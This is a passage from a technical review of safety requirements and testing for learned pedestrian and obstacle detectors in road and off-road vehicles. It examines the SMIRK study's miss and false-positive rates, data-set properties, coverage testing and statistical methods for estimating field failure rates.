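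The percentages in the first row of the table make the system look worse than it was, because Borg and colleagues divided the correct detections by all images within 80 metres, including about 5,900 that show no pedestrian. Even a perfect detector would have scored only 96.3%. The detector found the pedestrian in 99.9% of the images that contain one, and in 98.0% with the autoencoder.

### False positives per image

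A false positive rate is normally the number of false alarms divided by the number of cases in which an alarm would be wrong. For an object detector, these cases cannot be counted because every empty patch of an image is one. SMIRK's requirement therefore uses false positives per image, the number of false detections divided by the number of images.

The false alarm rate per image depends heavily on which images the developer puts in the test set. In the final test, 1,000 of the 208,884 images show a cube or a pyramid. The published counts imply that the detector alone reported a pedestrian in 456 of these, or 46%. In an earlier internal test with spheres and cones, the figure was 69%. Yet the rate across the whole final test set was 0.21% within 80 metres, because almost all the other images showed a person. The team could have halved that rate by doubling the number of pedestrian images,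 without changing the model.

The detector's confidence threshold did not carry over to new objects either. A detector gives each box a confidence score and counts only boxes that score above the threshold. A higher threshold gives fewer false positives but more misses. The team chose 0.448 because it kept false positives to 0.1% of images on data held back from training, where cylinders were the only shape. On cubes and pyramids, the same threshold gave twice the permitted rate of false positives.

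The autoencoder solved this problem by rejecting every shape in both tests. However, the tests were very limited, because a plain geometric solid looks much less like a person than a scarecrow or a fence post with a jacket on it does.

The requirement also does not limit how often the car brakes unnecessarily, known as ghost braking. At ten images a second, the 0.1% limit would allow 36 false detections an hour if the detector ran continuously. SMIRK's detector runs only when the radar reports an object less than four seconds ahead, so the number of ghost brakings per hour depends on how often that happens. A developer who wants to limit ghost braking should state the limit per hour or per kilometre and test it on recordings with a realistic share of harmless objects.

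### The construction worker

The autoencoder removed 307 false positives within 80 metres and added 2,762 misses, all within 50 metres of the car. The miss rate at that range rose from 0.18% to 3.2%, still below the 7% limit.

The construction worker accounts for 2,546 of the added misses, the child for 203 and the businesswoman for 13. The autoencoder had trained on a man in casual clothes, a man in a business suit and a woman in business casual dress, and the worker apparently looked too different from all three. The results table lists the worker's misses under "male pedestrians" because he is the only man in the final test, but this label obscures the likely cause.

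Each figure appears in roughly 29,000 images within 50 metres, so SMIRK missed the worker in almost 9% of them. That exceeds the 7% limit and breaks the requirement to identify people regardless of appearance. SMIRK met the limits when Borg and colleagues checked them separately for the child, whom they considered the hardest case, but it would have failed the same check for the worker.

This may be the study's most useful result for unmanned vehicles. The people near a yard tractor or a mine truck are mostly workers in work clothes. A check that rejects whatever looks unfamiliar will also reject people who look unfamiliar. An average over all pedestrians can hide a group that the system handles badly, so a developer needs a separate limit on missed detections for each group of people the vehicle will encounter.

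People only partly in view were even harder to detect. The detector found 84% of people cut off by the edge of the image when used alone, and 78% when used with the autoencoder. Alone, it missed 165 of these people, the same as its total number of misses within 50 metres, so its close-range misses were very probably all people just entering the picture, whom the car has least time to avoid. The team recorded the problem in its log of erroneous behaviour. SMIRK's roads have no objects that could hide a person, so the tests do not cover someone half hidden by a parked trailer or a hedge.

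### One percent or three

The requirement on runs of images guards against errors that persist. In 99% of all sequences of five consecutive images, each covering half a second, SMIRK must miss a pedestrian in no more than one image.

The results table uses a limit of 3% instead. The detector alone meets both limits, at 0.13%. The combined system, at 2.3%, meets the 3% limit but not the written requirement. The version in the *Software Quality Journal* still has 99% in the requirement and 3% in the results. The discrepancy may be a typing error in one of the two places, but it determines whether the combined system met its requirements.

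The sequences also show how errors cluster, which the York lane-centring study did not measure. With the autoencoder, SMIRK missed a pedestrian in about 2% of the images that showed one within 80 metres. If these misses were independent, about 0.37% of sequences would contain two or more. The measured share is six times as high. For the detector alone, the measured share is roughly seventy times what would be expected if misses were independent, although the numbers are much smaller. Assuming that images are independent gives far too optimistic a result, even in a simulator with almost no variation.

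Once the autoencoder has rejected an object, SMIRK ignores that object for the rest of the encounter, whatever later images show. This rule is reasonable for a pyramid, but if the autoencoder wrongly rejects a worker in a single image, SMIRK will not brake for that worker. If the test scored each image separately, the 3.2% understates how often SMIRK would fail to brake for a person.

The requirement itself also has a gap. A system that detects 99 people in every image but never detects the hundredth would pass, because only 1% of its sequences have two or more misses. To close the gap, the requirement must also limit how many consecutive images the system can miss any one person in. At 70 km/h, that limit would have to be below the 26 images that the car has to spare.

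### Where the 93% came from

The 93% comes from an example in York's AMLAS guidance. Borg and colleagues adopted it, then checked it in a feasibility analysis and again in driving tests. They adapted most of the other performance limits from an earlier study of pedestrian detection at crossings. None of the limits is based on a tolerable accident rate.

The driving tests cannot confirm that finding 93% of pedestrians is enough, because the model they used found about 98%. With that model, the system braked in time in the tested situations. A system whose model finds 93% might do so too, but the team did not test one.

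Whether a 7% miss rate is tolerable depends on whether the misses are scattered or concentrated on the same people. Converting the limit into an accident rate would also require estimating how often a pedestrian is in the car's path and the driver does not react. The team could have estimated this from Swedish accident statistics, but it used them only to decide the mix of pedestrians in the data.

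The borrowed threshold still had some use because it gave the team a fixed target before testing began, and a target that anyone can look up is harder to change quietly afterwards. But meeting that threshold is not evidence that a car is safe enough.

### The driving tests

The team also drove the complete system in the simulator. It divided each variable, such as the car's speed or the pedestrian's starting point, into a few ranges, which gave 2,430 possible combinations with a pedestrian. It selected 25 of these that together cover every pair of ranges. Another 13 tests put a shape in the car's path. The team then repeated all 38 tests with random changes of up to 10% in the numbers.

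SMIRK braked in all 25 pedestrian tests, including the four with the construction worker, each time at the first image after the radar's trigger. It never braked for a shape.

The car still hit the pedestrian in two of the 25 tests. In one, it was travelling at 11 m/s with the pedestrian 15 metres ahead, and it slowed to 3.1 m/s before the impact. In the other, it was travelling at 16 m/s towards a person running at it from 20 metres away, and it hit them at 15.99 m/s. Both tests count as passes because the criterion was that SMIRK starts to brake.

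The second crash is odd because a car that starts braking at 7 m/s² when the runner is 20 metres away should lose more than half its speed before the impact. This car lost only 0.01 m/s, so its brakes had almost no time to act, and the radar probably reported the runner very late. The team's delay measure would not reveal this, because it starts only when the radar reports. A better criterion would set a maximum impact speed, similar to ASTM's energy test for industrial vehicles.

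The number of tests is also small. The team chose the 50 drives with a pedestrian to cover the ODD evenly, so they were not a random sample of real encounters. Even if they had been, 50 successes would rule out only failure rates above about 6% at 95% confidence.

### Without a driver

The team rated missing a pedestrian as very severe but highly controllable, because the driver can brake. It considered ghost braking almost uncontrollable, because the driver has no time to counteract it. Given these ratings, it makes sense to accept some extra misses in exchange for fewer false alarms. When SMIRK misses a pedestrian, the driver is no worse off than in a car without the system, unless the driver has come to rely on it.

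SMIRK's response to unfamiliar objects depends on the same assumption. When the autoencoder rejects an object, the system does nothing and leaves the decision to the driver. A driverless vehicle would then keep driving towards an object that the radar has already detected less than four seconds ahead.

Removing the driver therefore reverses the priorities. Each miss that lasts long enough becomes a collision, so the miss limits have to be much tighter. Braking for a false alarm matters less if nobody is aboard to fall and nobody is following closely. In a depot at walking pace it mostly causes delay, but on a public road a car behind can still run into the vehicle. A detector tuned for driver assistance probably has a confidence threshold that is too high for a driverless vehicle, so the buyer should ask the supplier for the miss rate at other thresholds.

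More importantly, a driverless vehicle should by default slow down or stop for any object in its path unless the learned component positively identifies the object as harmless. SMIRK's detector and autoencoder would then be used to decide when the vehicle may keep going, instead of when it should brake. If the autoencoder flagged a worker as unfamiliar, the vehicle would stop, and the error would cause only a delay. The dangerous error would be to classify a person as something the vehicle may drive over.

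In a field, the vehicle will need to drive through most of the grass and branches that its radar detects. The developer then has to limit how often the vehicle wrongly decides that it can drive through an object, and will need test images of people in tall grass. The vehicle also has to detect people who kneel, sit or lie on the ground. SMIRK's ODD excludes them, but the requirements for this vehicle must cover people such as a farm worker bending over a crop or a wounded soldier.

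The four-second trigger needs recalculating as well. A vehicle moving at 5 m/s with a stopping distance of 6.7 metres must start responding at least 1.3 seconds before it would reach a stationary person. With a four-second trigger, the vehicle would respond to everything within 20 metres, which could stop it every few moments in a busy yard.

### Weighting errors by their danger

SMIRK's image tests count every error equally. A miss at 45 metres, with many images still to come, counts as much as a miss at 12 metres.

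The tests also penalise errors that do no harm. They accept a detection only if the detector's box and the true box have an intersection over union (the area they share divided by the total area they cover) of at least 0.5. Borg and colleagues show two examples in which the detector found the pedestrian but drew the box too large or too small. Both count as false positives, although braking would have been correct. None of the 23 false positives that remained within 80 metres after the autoencoder's filtering was a cube or a pyramid, and most were probably real people in badly fitting boxes.

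Safety-weighted metrics try to correct this by giving more weight to errors that could lead to a collision. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025), a recent posting of older work, combines the quality and timing of detections in a single score for one particular vehicle. This score can differ considerably from recall. In the paper's simulated scenarios, a result with a recall of 0.50 scored 0.47 for safety, while one with a recall of 0.35 scored 0.58.

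*EPSM* (2025) evaluates object detection and lane detection together. It classifies how critical each object is and uses models based on real-world data to estimate the severity of a possible collision. It can score single images or, with a tracker, whole sequences. According to the paper, the metric cannot guarantee a vehicle's safety because it covers only perception and recorded data.

A metric of this kind is useful only if better scores go with fewer crashes. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) tests this for its metric, USC, by comparing scores with collision rates in a simulation where the vehicle acts on what it detects. USC applies simple geometric conditions to the three-dimensional boxes that most detectors already produce. The paper also describes an alternative, in which engineers run the planner once on the detected objects and once on the true ones, then compare the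 two plans. This captures the effect of an error more directly, but the result applies only to that planner.

The comparison with collision rates matters most for setting requirements. A weighted score needs a pass mark just as recall does, and a developer could borrow one from an example as easily as SMIRK's team borrowed 93%. A developer who knows how the score relates to collisions can instead derive the pass mark from the tolerable collision rate. That relationship holds only for the simulated vehicle, speeds and traffic, so a developer of a field robot would have to measure it again. Bounding boxes may also not suit rough ground. They fit a car or a person well, but a ditch or a soft bank has no obvious box, so a metric that relies on boxes will not count a missed ditch or bank.

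## Requirements on training data and operating conditions

SMIRK probably rejected the construction worker because its training images showed nobody like him; no line of code made it do so. A requirement to detect workers therefore means that the training data must include them.

*The importance of intent* (University of York, 2019), by Rob Ashmore of the UK defence laboratory Dstl, explains how to find cases that a requirement covers but does not mention. Its example is an aircraft function that may act only when the aircraft is on the ground. Engineers could rely on switches that sense weight on the wheels, but a switch can break, a crosswind can put all the weight on one side, and wheels can slide on a wet runway without turning. The requirement has to hold in all these cases. For a learned component, Ashmore would ask how the training data represent each case and how the tests address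 it.

According to Abbaspour and colleagues, ISO/PAS 8800, the specification for learned components in road vehicles, calls for a trace from each safety requirement to the matching data requirements and back again. With the backward trace, somebody who wants to delete a batch of blurred images can check which safety requirement they served.

### Four properties of a data set

Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020), in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, worked through these steps for a self-driving car in Britain. SMIRK's team adapted several of its limits from this study. The car must stop if a pedestrian is crossing, so its detector must find people on the crossing, or within a metre of it, from 50 metres away. Gauerhof's team gives 50 metres as the comfortable stopping distance from 60 km/h. Braking at the assumed rate of 20 km/h per second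 takes 25 metres, which leaves 1.5 seconds to react.

The team used this to derive 14 requirements on the data, grouped under four properties. Relevant data show what the vehicle will encounter, as its own sensors would record it. Complete data cover the whole ODD. Accurate data have correct labels. In balanced data, no important class or feature is much rarer than the others. The team then used the list to check JAAD, a public set of pedestrian videos recorded from cars in North America and Eastern Europe.

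| Property | What the data must contain | What the check of JAAD found |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | Road images from a vehicle's viewpoint, UK types of crossing and pedestrian, a similar camera in a similar position | No UK crossings, umbrellas, waterproof jackets or people with disabilities; camera accepted |
| Complete | A "sufficient range" of surroundings, pedestrians, distances, partly hidden people and sensor failures | Some rain and snow, but no fog, sunset or running people; most pedestrians very close; no sensor failures |
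| Accurate | A label for every pedestrian, in a box that holds the whole person and is at most 10% too large in any dimension | Too little information about how the boxes were checked |
| Balanced | Comparable numbers for each relevant class and feature | No control over the numbers |

Gauerhof and colleagues conclude that JAAD is not good enough for this car, as they expected of a public data set. They may even have been too lenient about the camera. They accepted it because its resolution and position were close to those of the car's camera, but they also warn that lenses differ in distortion and later mention that JAAD's makers used consumer video cameras.

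The requirement on box size is the easiest to check. For a person half a metre wide, the 10% limit allows a labelling error of 5 centimetres, well below the 50 centimetres by which the detector may misplace a pedestrian. The five completeness requirements are much weaker because they all depend on the word "sufficient", so two engineers could disagree about whether a data set passes. A developer could replace the word with a count, such as "at least 500 different people between 40 and 60 metres away, at least 100 of them partly hidden". The count should be of people rather than images, since 500 images of one person add little.

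Balanced training data helps a model learn rare cases. However, a balanced test set does not show how often the model will fail in use, because that also depends on how often each case occurs, which engineers call the operational profile.

ISO/PAS 8800 has a longer list of properties, and the most important addition is probably independence, which means that no information leaks from the training data into the test data. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil et al., 2025) gives the example of a team that splits one video between the two sets. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the team would be testing the model on near-copies of its training images. The paper also cites research on models that draw road maps from sensor data. Two popular data sets for this task include the same places in training and testing, and the models performed significantly worse once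 researchers used separate places for each. The developer of a yard tractor, who may have recordings from only two or three depots, should therefore reserve all recordings from one depot for testing.

### How an average hides a weak subgroup

Gauerhof and colleagues also trained a detector on JAAD and measured its log-average miss rate, which averages the share of missed people over several settings of the detector's threshold. The rate was 29.03% for everyone taller than 50 pixels in the image. For fully visible people, it was 7.47% at heights of 200 to 400 pixels and 46.78% at 50 to 75 pixels. It rose to 62.18% for people of that smallest size who were more than three-quarters hidden. People who look small are mostly far away, and the 50-metre requirement is meant to cover them.

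A model can perform well on average and still perform badly on one group, as with SMIRK's construction worker, and the danger grows when that group is more common in use than in the test. Suppose a developer tests a farm robot's model on 10,000 images, each of a different person. The model misses 1% of the 9,800 people who are standing and 40% of the 200 who are crouching. That makes 98 misses plus 80, or 1.78% overall, so the model passes a 2% limit. If the robot then works in a strawberry field where half the people are crouching, it will miss 20.5% of the people there.

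Subgroup results also need careful interpretation. The detector missed 39.30% of the small, fully visible pedestrians in snow, a lower rate than across all weather. Snow is unlikely to make people easier to see from a distance. The images came from only five locations, most of them from one, and the snow was lying on the ground, not falling. The street may explain the difference better than the weather does. Separating the two effects would require images from several streets, each with and without snow.

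### Partial operational domains

AMLAS has developers write performance and robustness requirements separately. In their lane-centring study, Shahbeigi and colleagues combine them, by attaching each set of performance requirements to the parts of the ODD in which it must hold. These parts are the partial operational domains from their template, and the team builds them up step by step:

1. The team starts with one simple domain, such as a highway in sunshine, and derives the performance requirements for it.
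2. ML engineers, safety engineers and specialists in the field decide which other attributes of the ODD could affect the model. They record the ones they leave out.
3. The team changes one attribute, for example from sun to rain, to create a new domain with its own requirements.
4. It merges the new domain with the earlier ones and goes back to step 3.

The process stops when the merged domains cover everything in the ODD that is relevant to the model. If the team discovers another relevant attribute before then, it has to update both the domains and the requirements.

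The method gives a developer a definite list to complete, but the quality of that list depends on the judgement in step 2. Shahbeigi and colleagues suggest that road surface quality matters for lane detection and that ambient temperature may not. Yet *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) includes extreme temperature among the factors that can degrade a camera's image. A team that left temperature out would reach the stopping point too early, without any sign that something was missing.

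Merging domains can also hide gaps in testing. If a team has tested fresh markings in sun and rain, but worn markings only in sun, the merged domain still includes worn markings in rain, which is probably the hardest of the four cases. The lane-centring study leaves the detailed specification of domains to later work.

The edge of the operational design domain (ODD) matters more when a vehicle has no driver. Gauerhof and colleagues do not require their detector to work outside the ODD, because the car would then switch to a fail-safe mode or to manual driving. An unmanned vehicle has no driver to take over if fog puts it outside its ODD in the middle of a field. Its training data should therefore cover conditions some way outside the ODD, so that the model still works while the vehicle comes to a stop.

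### A million combinations

Suppose an operational design domain has ten attributes, such as light, rain, dust and the posture of people, with four values each. That gives 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. At one minute per test, trying each combination once would take about two years of continuous testing.

Pairwise testing requires far fewer tests. The ten attributes form 45 pairs, and each pair has 16 combinations of values, so there are 720 value pairs to cover. Each test covers 45 of them. In *Covering and radius-covering arrays*, Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues (2010) found a list of 24 tests that covers every value pair for twelve attributes with four values each. Leaving out two of those attributes gives a 24-test plan for ten.

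| Plan | Tests | Value pairs covered, of 720 | Three-way combinations covered, of 7,680 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change one attribute at a time from a starting point | 31 | 315 | 1,200 |
| Pairwise | 24 | 720 | At most 2,880 |
| Every combination | 1,048,576 | 720 | 7,680 |

The pairwise plan needs fewer tests than changing one attribute at a time and covers more than twice as many pairs. But it leaves out at least 4,800 of the three-way combinations. If the model fails only when the sun is low, the ground is wet and the person is crouching, the 24 tests will more likely than not miss the failure.

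Whether this matters depends on how many conditions must combine to cause a failure. *TestifAI* (2026), on testing deep learning systems, notes that the approach assumes most failures need only a few. The evidence for that assumption comes largely from ordinary software. LogiGear Magazine's *combinatorial software testing* reports on a web server in which single values caused about 40% of failures and pairs of values another 30%, so pairwise tests would have triggered about 70%. Combinations of three or fewer values accounted for almost 90%. According to the US standards institute NIST, testing combinations of up to six values is enough to find all errors in most software packages. However, random tests can do better than pairwise ones, as Kuhn, Kacker and Lei found when they compared equal numbers of each on a simulated computer network.

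One passed test per pair of values is weak evidence for a learned model, because a detector may find one crouching person in the rain and miss the next, whereas a conventional program that handles a pair correctly once will usually do so again. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes a minimum test set with a required number of tests in each chosen combination, extra tests at the boundaries of each range, and coverage of all two-way or three-way combinations of the influential factors. Testers then use the pairwise list to search for failures, and run the repeated tests on the combinations that the hazard analysis identifies as dangerous.

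### Situation coverage

Situation coverage measures how many of a vehicle's possible situations its developers have dealt with. They choose the factors that matter, give each a few values and list the combinations in a grid.

Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues use such grids to write requirements for a camera that gets dirty, scratched or old. They start from an existing list of thirty factors that degrade car cameras and keep those that change the brightness or position of pixels. They sort these into five groups and build a grid for each. The grids contain 72 situations for manufacturing differences, 36 for ageing, 108 for use of the vehicle, 12 for the environment and 24 for interactions with other systems. Each situation becomes a domain in which a performance requirement must hold. For example, the requirement to detect pedestrians from 50 metres would apply first with an undamaged camera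 and then in the other situations.

The five grids add up to 252 situations, which a team could work through. But low light and a scratched lens are in separate grids, so no situation combines them. A single grid for all five groups would have more than 80 million situations. The vehicle also can't be required to keep working in every situation. The paper defines a "high" level of scratching as one that impairs object detection, so a detector can't be expected to perform normally at that level. The requirement there should be that the vehicle detects the damage and stops. This is a position paper without experiments, and it leaves which domains to test first to future work.

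Proma, Vázquez and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Safety Verification for an Autonomous Ground Vehicle*, apply the idea to an unmanned vehicle that patrols a warehouse. Their grid has 16 situations, defined by four yes-or-no factors: whether the vehicle is passing through a door, and whether an obstacle, a person or another vehicle is present. They add the probability of moving from each situation to every other one, or to a failure, and calculate the chance of failing in fewer than ten steps. The results range from 0.11 to 0.44, depending on where the vehicle starts.

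These figures illustrate the method and should not be read as measurements of a real warehouse. The safest starting point was the one with an obstacle, a person and another vehicle all present, at 0.11, while an empty warehouse scored 0.20. The study does not give the length of a step, so readers cannot convert the results into failures per hour. More worryingly, the team assumes that tests never produced the four situations with an obstacle in a doorway and drops them from the calculation, even though its own hazard analysis identified doorways as critical. An untested situation should count against the vehicle, or at least remain visible in the result.

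There is little evidence so far that situation coverage finds more faults than simpler methods. In *SCALOFT* (Proma, Hodge and Alexander, 2025), a simulated drone flew through a mine with 32 possible situations, and the method detected all three planted faults. With so few faults and no comparison with random testing, this shows only that the method can work. *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* (2019) compared the two methods and found little advantage for situation coverage. However, its planted faults were easy to find, and about a third of the runs had an accident even without a planted fault. The grid of situations is still useful as a record, because it lets an assessor see which ones nobody has tested.

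### Fields, mines and changing ground

Much of this applies to vehicles that drive on roads. York's requirement for lane detection applies only when lane markings are visible, so any model would satisfy it on a farm track with no markings. Public data sets recorded from cars are also of limited relevance to a robot with a camera at knee height.

Developers of off-road vehicles often have to collect their own training data. For *Visual-Based Perception for Autonomous Vehicles in Off-Road Environment Using Deep Learning*, Alves Ferreira Neto (2022) collected almost 12,000 images on unpaved roads and on a test track built to resemble an open-pit mine, including some taken at night, in rain or in dust. His models label each pixel as passable ground, an obstacle or something else, because the track may have no explicit edge. Eight cameras recorded at the same time, so the dataset may cover far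 fewer separate moments than it has images.

Labels for passable ground are harder to check than boxes around people. A 10% tolerance on box size works because a person has an outline, but two labellers may reasonably disagree about where a track ends and a soft verge begins. Driving logs partly solve this, since ground that the vehicle crossed without slipping was passable at the time. But they contain few examples of impassable ground, because people avoid driving into it.

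Even a correct label can go out of date within hours. A clay slope that is firm at noon may be slippery after a shower or in a dawn frost. A data set for such a vehicle should therefore record the time, recent rain and, if possible, the braking that the vehicle actually achieved. The images also need to show people farther away when grip is poor. On mud that allows braking at only 1 m/s², the 5 m/s vehicle from the earlier example needs 15 metres to stop instead of 6.7. A data set with nobody beyond 10 metres would therefore be incomplete after rain, even if it was sufficient for firm ground.

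### Synthetic data as evidence

Simulators and image generators can supply cases that are rare or too dangerous to stage, such as a child running in front of a mine truck. Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues describe how developers use these tools to fill gaps in real recordings, and they note that newer generative models can produce whole driving scenes. They recommend validating with both simulation and real-world tests.

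A failure on a plausible synthetic image is useful because it gives engineers something to investigate. A pass is less useful, because it counts as evidence about the real vehicle only if someone shows that the model would respond the same way to a real scene. Gauerhof and colleagues accept synthetic images of missing crossings as a partial solution if they are very close to real ones, but would prefer to record more real images. They also note that a simulation of worn camera lenses would need validation.

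*WM-Cov* (2026) makes coverage part of the test plan. It scores a set of generated driving scenes by the range of conditions, behaviours and failures they cover, individually and in pairs, and records whether each scene's outcome can be used as test evidence. This is better than counting every generated scene, but the final score is a weighted average, so a set can score well even if it lacks an important combination.

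A developer can test a synthetic image generator by recreating scenes for which real recordings exist and comparing the model's miss rates on the real and synthetic versions for each subgroup. If the model misses 2% of crouching people in both real and synthetic rain, the developer has some reason to trust the synthetic rain. Developers can't make this comparison for conditions that nobody has recorded, which is where they need synthetic data most, so they should trust the generator less the more a scene differs from the recorded ones. The training and test images should also come from different generators. Otherwise the model may learn one generator's quirks and pass the test because the test images contain the same quirks.

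## Estimating how often the model will fail in use

To convert the error rate on a balanced test set into a failure rate in use, engineers need the operational profile, a probability distribution over the inputs the vehicle will meet. They also need the number of separate people or obstacles the vehicle meets per hour, because safety goals are usually hourly rates and test results are usually percentages of images.

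Engineers need neither if they run the vehicle in its real surroundings and count failures, but this takes far too long for demanding safety goals.

### Counting hours without a failure

If a vehicle fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−λn). At λ = 3/n, this is e⁻³, or about 5%. After n failure-free hours, testers can therefore state with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. Here, 95% confidence means that a vehicle with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing the test.

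The table applies this rule to three targets from earlier sections.

| Target | Failure-free hours | Time for 100 vehicles running nonstop |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁸ per hour (York's lane-centring system) | 3 × 10⁸, or some 34,000 vehicle-years | 342 years |
| 10⁻⁶ per hour (yard tractor hits a person) | 3 × 10⁶ | 3.4 years |
| 4 × 10⁻⁵ per hour (the tractor's camera model, with a laser scanner as backup) | 75,000 | One month |

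The backup scanner makes the camera model's target testable, but testers have to record every failure of the camera model, even when the scanner stops the tractor. They also have to show that the two rarely fail together. A single failure during the test raises the required hours from 3/λ to about 4.7/λ.

For cars, the usual comparison is with human drivers, who had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in the US in 2013. To match that rate, the 3/n rule requires 275 million fatality-free miles, the figure in a widely cited RAND Corporation study. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain that such a figure assumes every mile carries the same risk and what happens in one mile does not affect any other. They consider these assumptions an acceptable approximation in many practical cases. The test routes must also resemble later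 use, and the testers must notice every failure.

It is hard to notice every failure when a safety driver is aboard, as is common in early trials, because if the driver brakes, nobody sees what the vehicle would have done. An automatic safety monitor causes the same problem, because a safe outcome after braking does not show that braking was necessary. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) describe how analysts can use recorded data to simulate what would have happened, but warn that the result depends on the simulation. The developer of an unmanned vehicle can't leave these cases out of the estimate, because no driver will be there to brake when the vehicle is in service.

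It is also doubtful that runs fail independently of one another. A field robot may work through a dry summer without failing, then fail repeatedly in the first wet week. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) allows for this by adding a second unknown, the probability that a run fails when the previous one did. Salako and Muhammad considered an assessor who is not fully certain that results are independent and wants to show a failure probability below 1%. As failure-free results accumulated, the lowest confidence the assessor could justify rose at first, then fell towards zero, because a very long series of runs without failure can also mean that conditions stayed easy. This is the worst case over every belief the assessor has not ruled out, so it is no reason to test less, but it does mean that testers should spread the hours over different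 conditions.

*Certified Control* (2021) notes that changing the code invalidates the mileage evidence, so strictly speaking, the count restarts at zero after a software update. Retraining is an especially broad change because it can alter the model's response to any input, including those it used to handle well. No version of a model will stay in use long enough to collect 34,000 vehicle-years of its own.

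### Adding prior evidence

Zhao and colleagues reduce the mileage by using what an assessor already knows. Ordinary Bayesian statistics needs a complete prior distribution over the possible failure rates, which is very hard to justify in detail. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a few beliefs, and the calculation uses whichever prior consistent with them gives the least favourable result.

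In the main example, the assessor is 90% confident before road testing that a car's fatality rate is at least a hundred times lower than the human rate. The least favourable prior puts this 90% at a hundredth of the human rate and the other 10% just above the human rate. The odds that the car is at least as safe as a human driver are 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1. The test therefore only has to roughly double the odds, which takes 69 million fatality-free miles instead of 275 million. An assessor who starts with 10% confidence needs 476 million.

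The saving in testing comes entirely from the prior, so the assessor needs a good reason for the 90%. Zhao and colleagues have in mind vehicles with simple safety subsystems that contain no machine learning and that engineers can verify by conventional methods. A neural network alone offers no comparable reason, and a developer who bases the 90% on the network's test accuracy is assuming most of the conclusion. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise requires relatively high prior confidence for the amount of testing to be feasible. The method also cannot support a claim of a lower failure rate than the one the assessor already had some confidence in.

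Zhao and colleagues expect less strict targets for industrial and farm vehicles in restricted areas. If the limit is one failure in 1,000 miles, and the assessor is already 90% confident that the rate is no worse than one in 10,000, fewer than 1,000 failure-free miles are enough. The 3/n rule requires about 3,000. But for a tractor moving at 5 m/s, this limit would allow a failure about every 90 hours. That might be acceptable for needless stops, but not for collisions with people.

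A failure during the test can defeat a Bayesian argument, depending on what the log records. Salako and Muhammad consider a monitor that either allows or blocks the vehicle's planned moves, so it can miss a danger or raise a false alarm. If the log shows only that an error occurred, a limited number of further correct results restores 95% confidence. If the log also shows the type of error, then in the worst case no amount of further testing restores confidence. This can happen when the assessor has set a minimum only for the total error rate, which leaves open the possibility that a good monitor raises false alarms but never misses a danger. Under that assumption, a single miss proves that the monitor is not good.

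Recovery is possible if the assessor can justify a small minimum rate for each type of error. In one of the paper's examples, recovery still required about a thousand times as many correct results as in the analysis that did not distinguish error types. Leaving error types out of the log therefore made the monitor look better than the evidence justified. Developers should record misses and false alarms separately from the first day of testing.

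### After an update or a move

Old mileage can count towards a new version, or towards the same version in a new city, if the assessor has some reason to think that the change made nothing worse. Zhao and colleagues work this out for a car that has completed its 69 million fatality-free miles:

| Confidence that the change made the car no less safe | Further fatality-free miles needed |
|---|---|
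| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

If the assessor is 80% confident that the new version is no worse than the old one, the new version needs more than twice as many miles as the old one needed from scratch. This is because the assessor had strong prior confidence in the old version, but for the new one has only the belief that it is no worse. For a retrained network, 99% confidence is a strong claim. Salako and Muhammad restrict their own results to the periods between significant updates.

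Moving an unchanged vehicle to new conditions is easier to justify. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a vehicle that has driven in a city through autumn and winter and will now drive there in spring and summer. The assessor is 90% confident that the new season is no more dangerous, because bad weather and poor light are rarer. In the paper's numerical example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones. With 200 summer scenarios, adding the winter evidence raises confidence that the vehicle fails in fewer than one in 1,000 scenarios from 84% to about 90%, and further winter driving adds little.

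Test evidence can be reused only when moving from harder conditions to easier ones. A farm robot's good record on dry ground does not justify claiming that it will do as well in mud, so a developer of off-road vehicles who wants to reuse evidence should test in the worst season first.

### Simulated miles

A simulator can run thousands of vehicle-years in a short time, but the 3/n rule then bounds only the failure rate in the simulator. As with synthetic images, the bound applies to the real vehicle only if real-world tests confirm that the simulator is realistic enough. The scenarios also have to cover the operational design domain.

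Importance sampling reduces the number of simulated trips needed. Testers simulate a rare scene more often than it occurs in use, then weight the failures by how rare the scene is. Suppose a child runs in front of the vehicle on one trip in 100,000, and the vehicle hits the child in one simulated case in 1,000. That scene contributes 10⁻⁸ collisions per trip, and testers can estimate it from tens of thousands of simulated cases instead of billions of ordinary trips. But if children appear ten times as often as the testers assumed, the risk from that scene is ten times their estimate. The total also omits the risk from any scene that nobody simulated.

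### Weighting errors by the operational profile

Researchers at Liverpool, Heriot-Watt, Imperial College and the UK defence laboratory Dstl have developed a way to estimate a learned classifier's failure probability from its inputs. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, define the probability of misclassification per random input as

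λ = ∫ I(x) Op(x) dx

Here I(x) is 1 if the model misclassifies input x and 0 if it does not, and Op(x) is the density of the operational profile at x. Pai used the same idea to justify putting a learned model in a fault tree. Dong and colleagues estimate the integral in four steps:

1. They divide the possible inputs into cells so small that everything in a cell should have the same correct label. They choose the size from the smallest distance between recorded inputs with different labels.
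2. They estimate each cell's weight, which is the probability that the next input falls in it. To do so, they spread a little probability around every recorded input and add it up.
3. They run the model on random variations within each cell and count the wrong answers. This is a test of local robustness, except that the answer has to be correct as well as stable. A classifier that answers "dog" to everything is perfectly robust and useless.
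4. They multiply each cell's weight by its failure probability and add the products. For an upper bound with 97.5% confidence, they add 1.96 standard deviations.

Take a yard tractor whose inputs fall into only three cells. (Real cells would be far smaller.)

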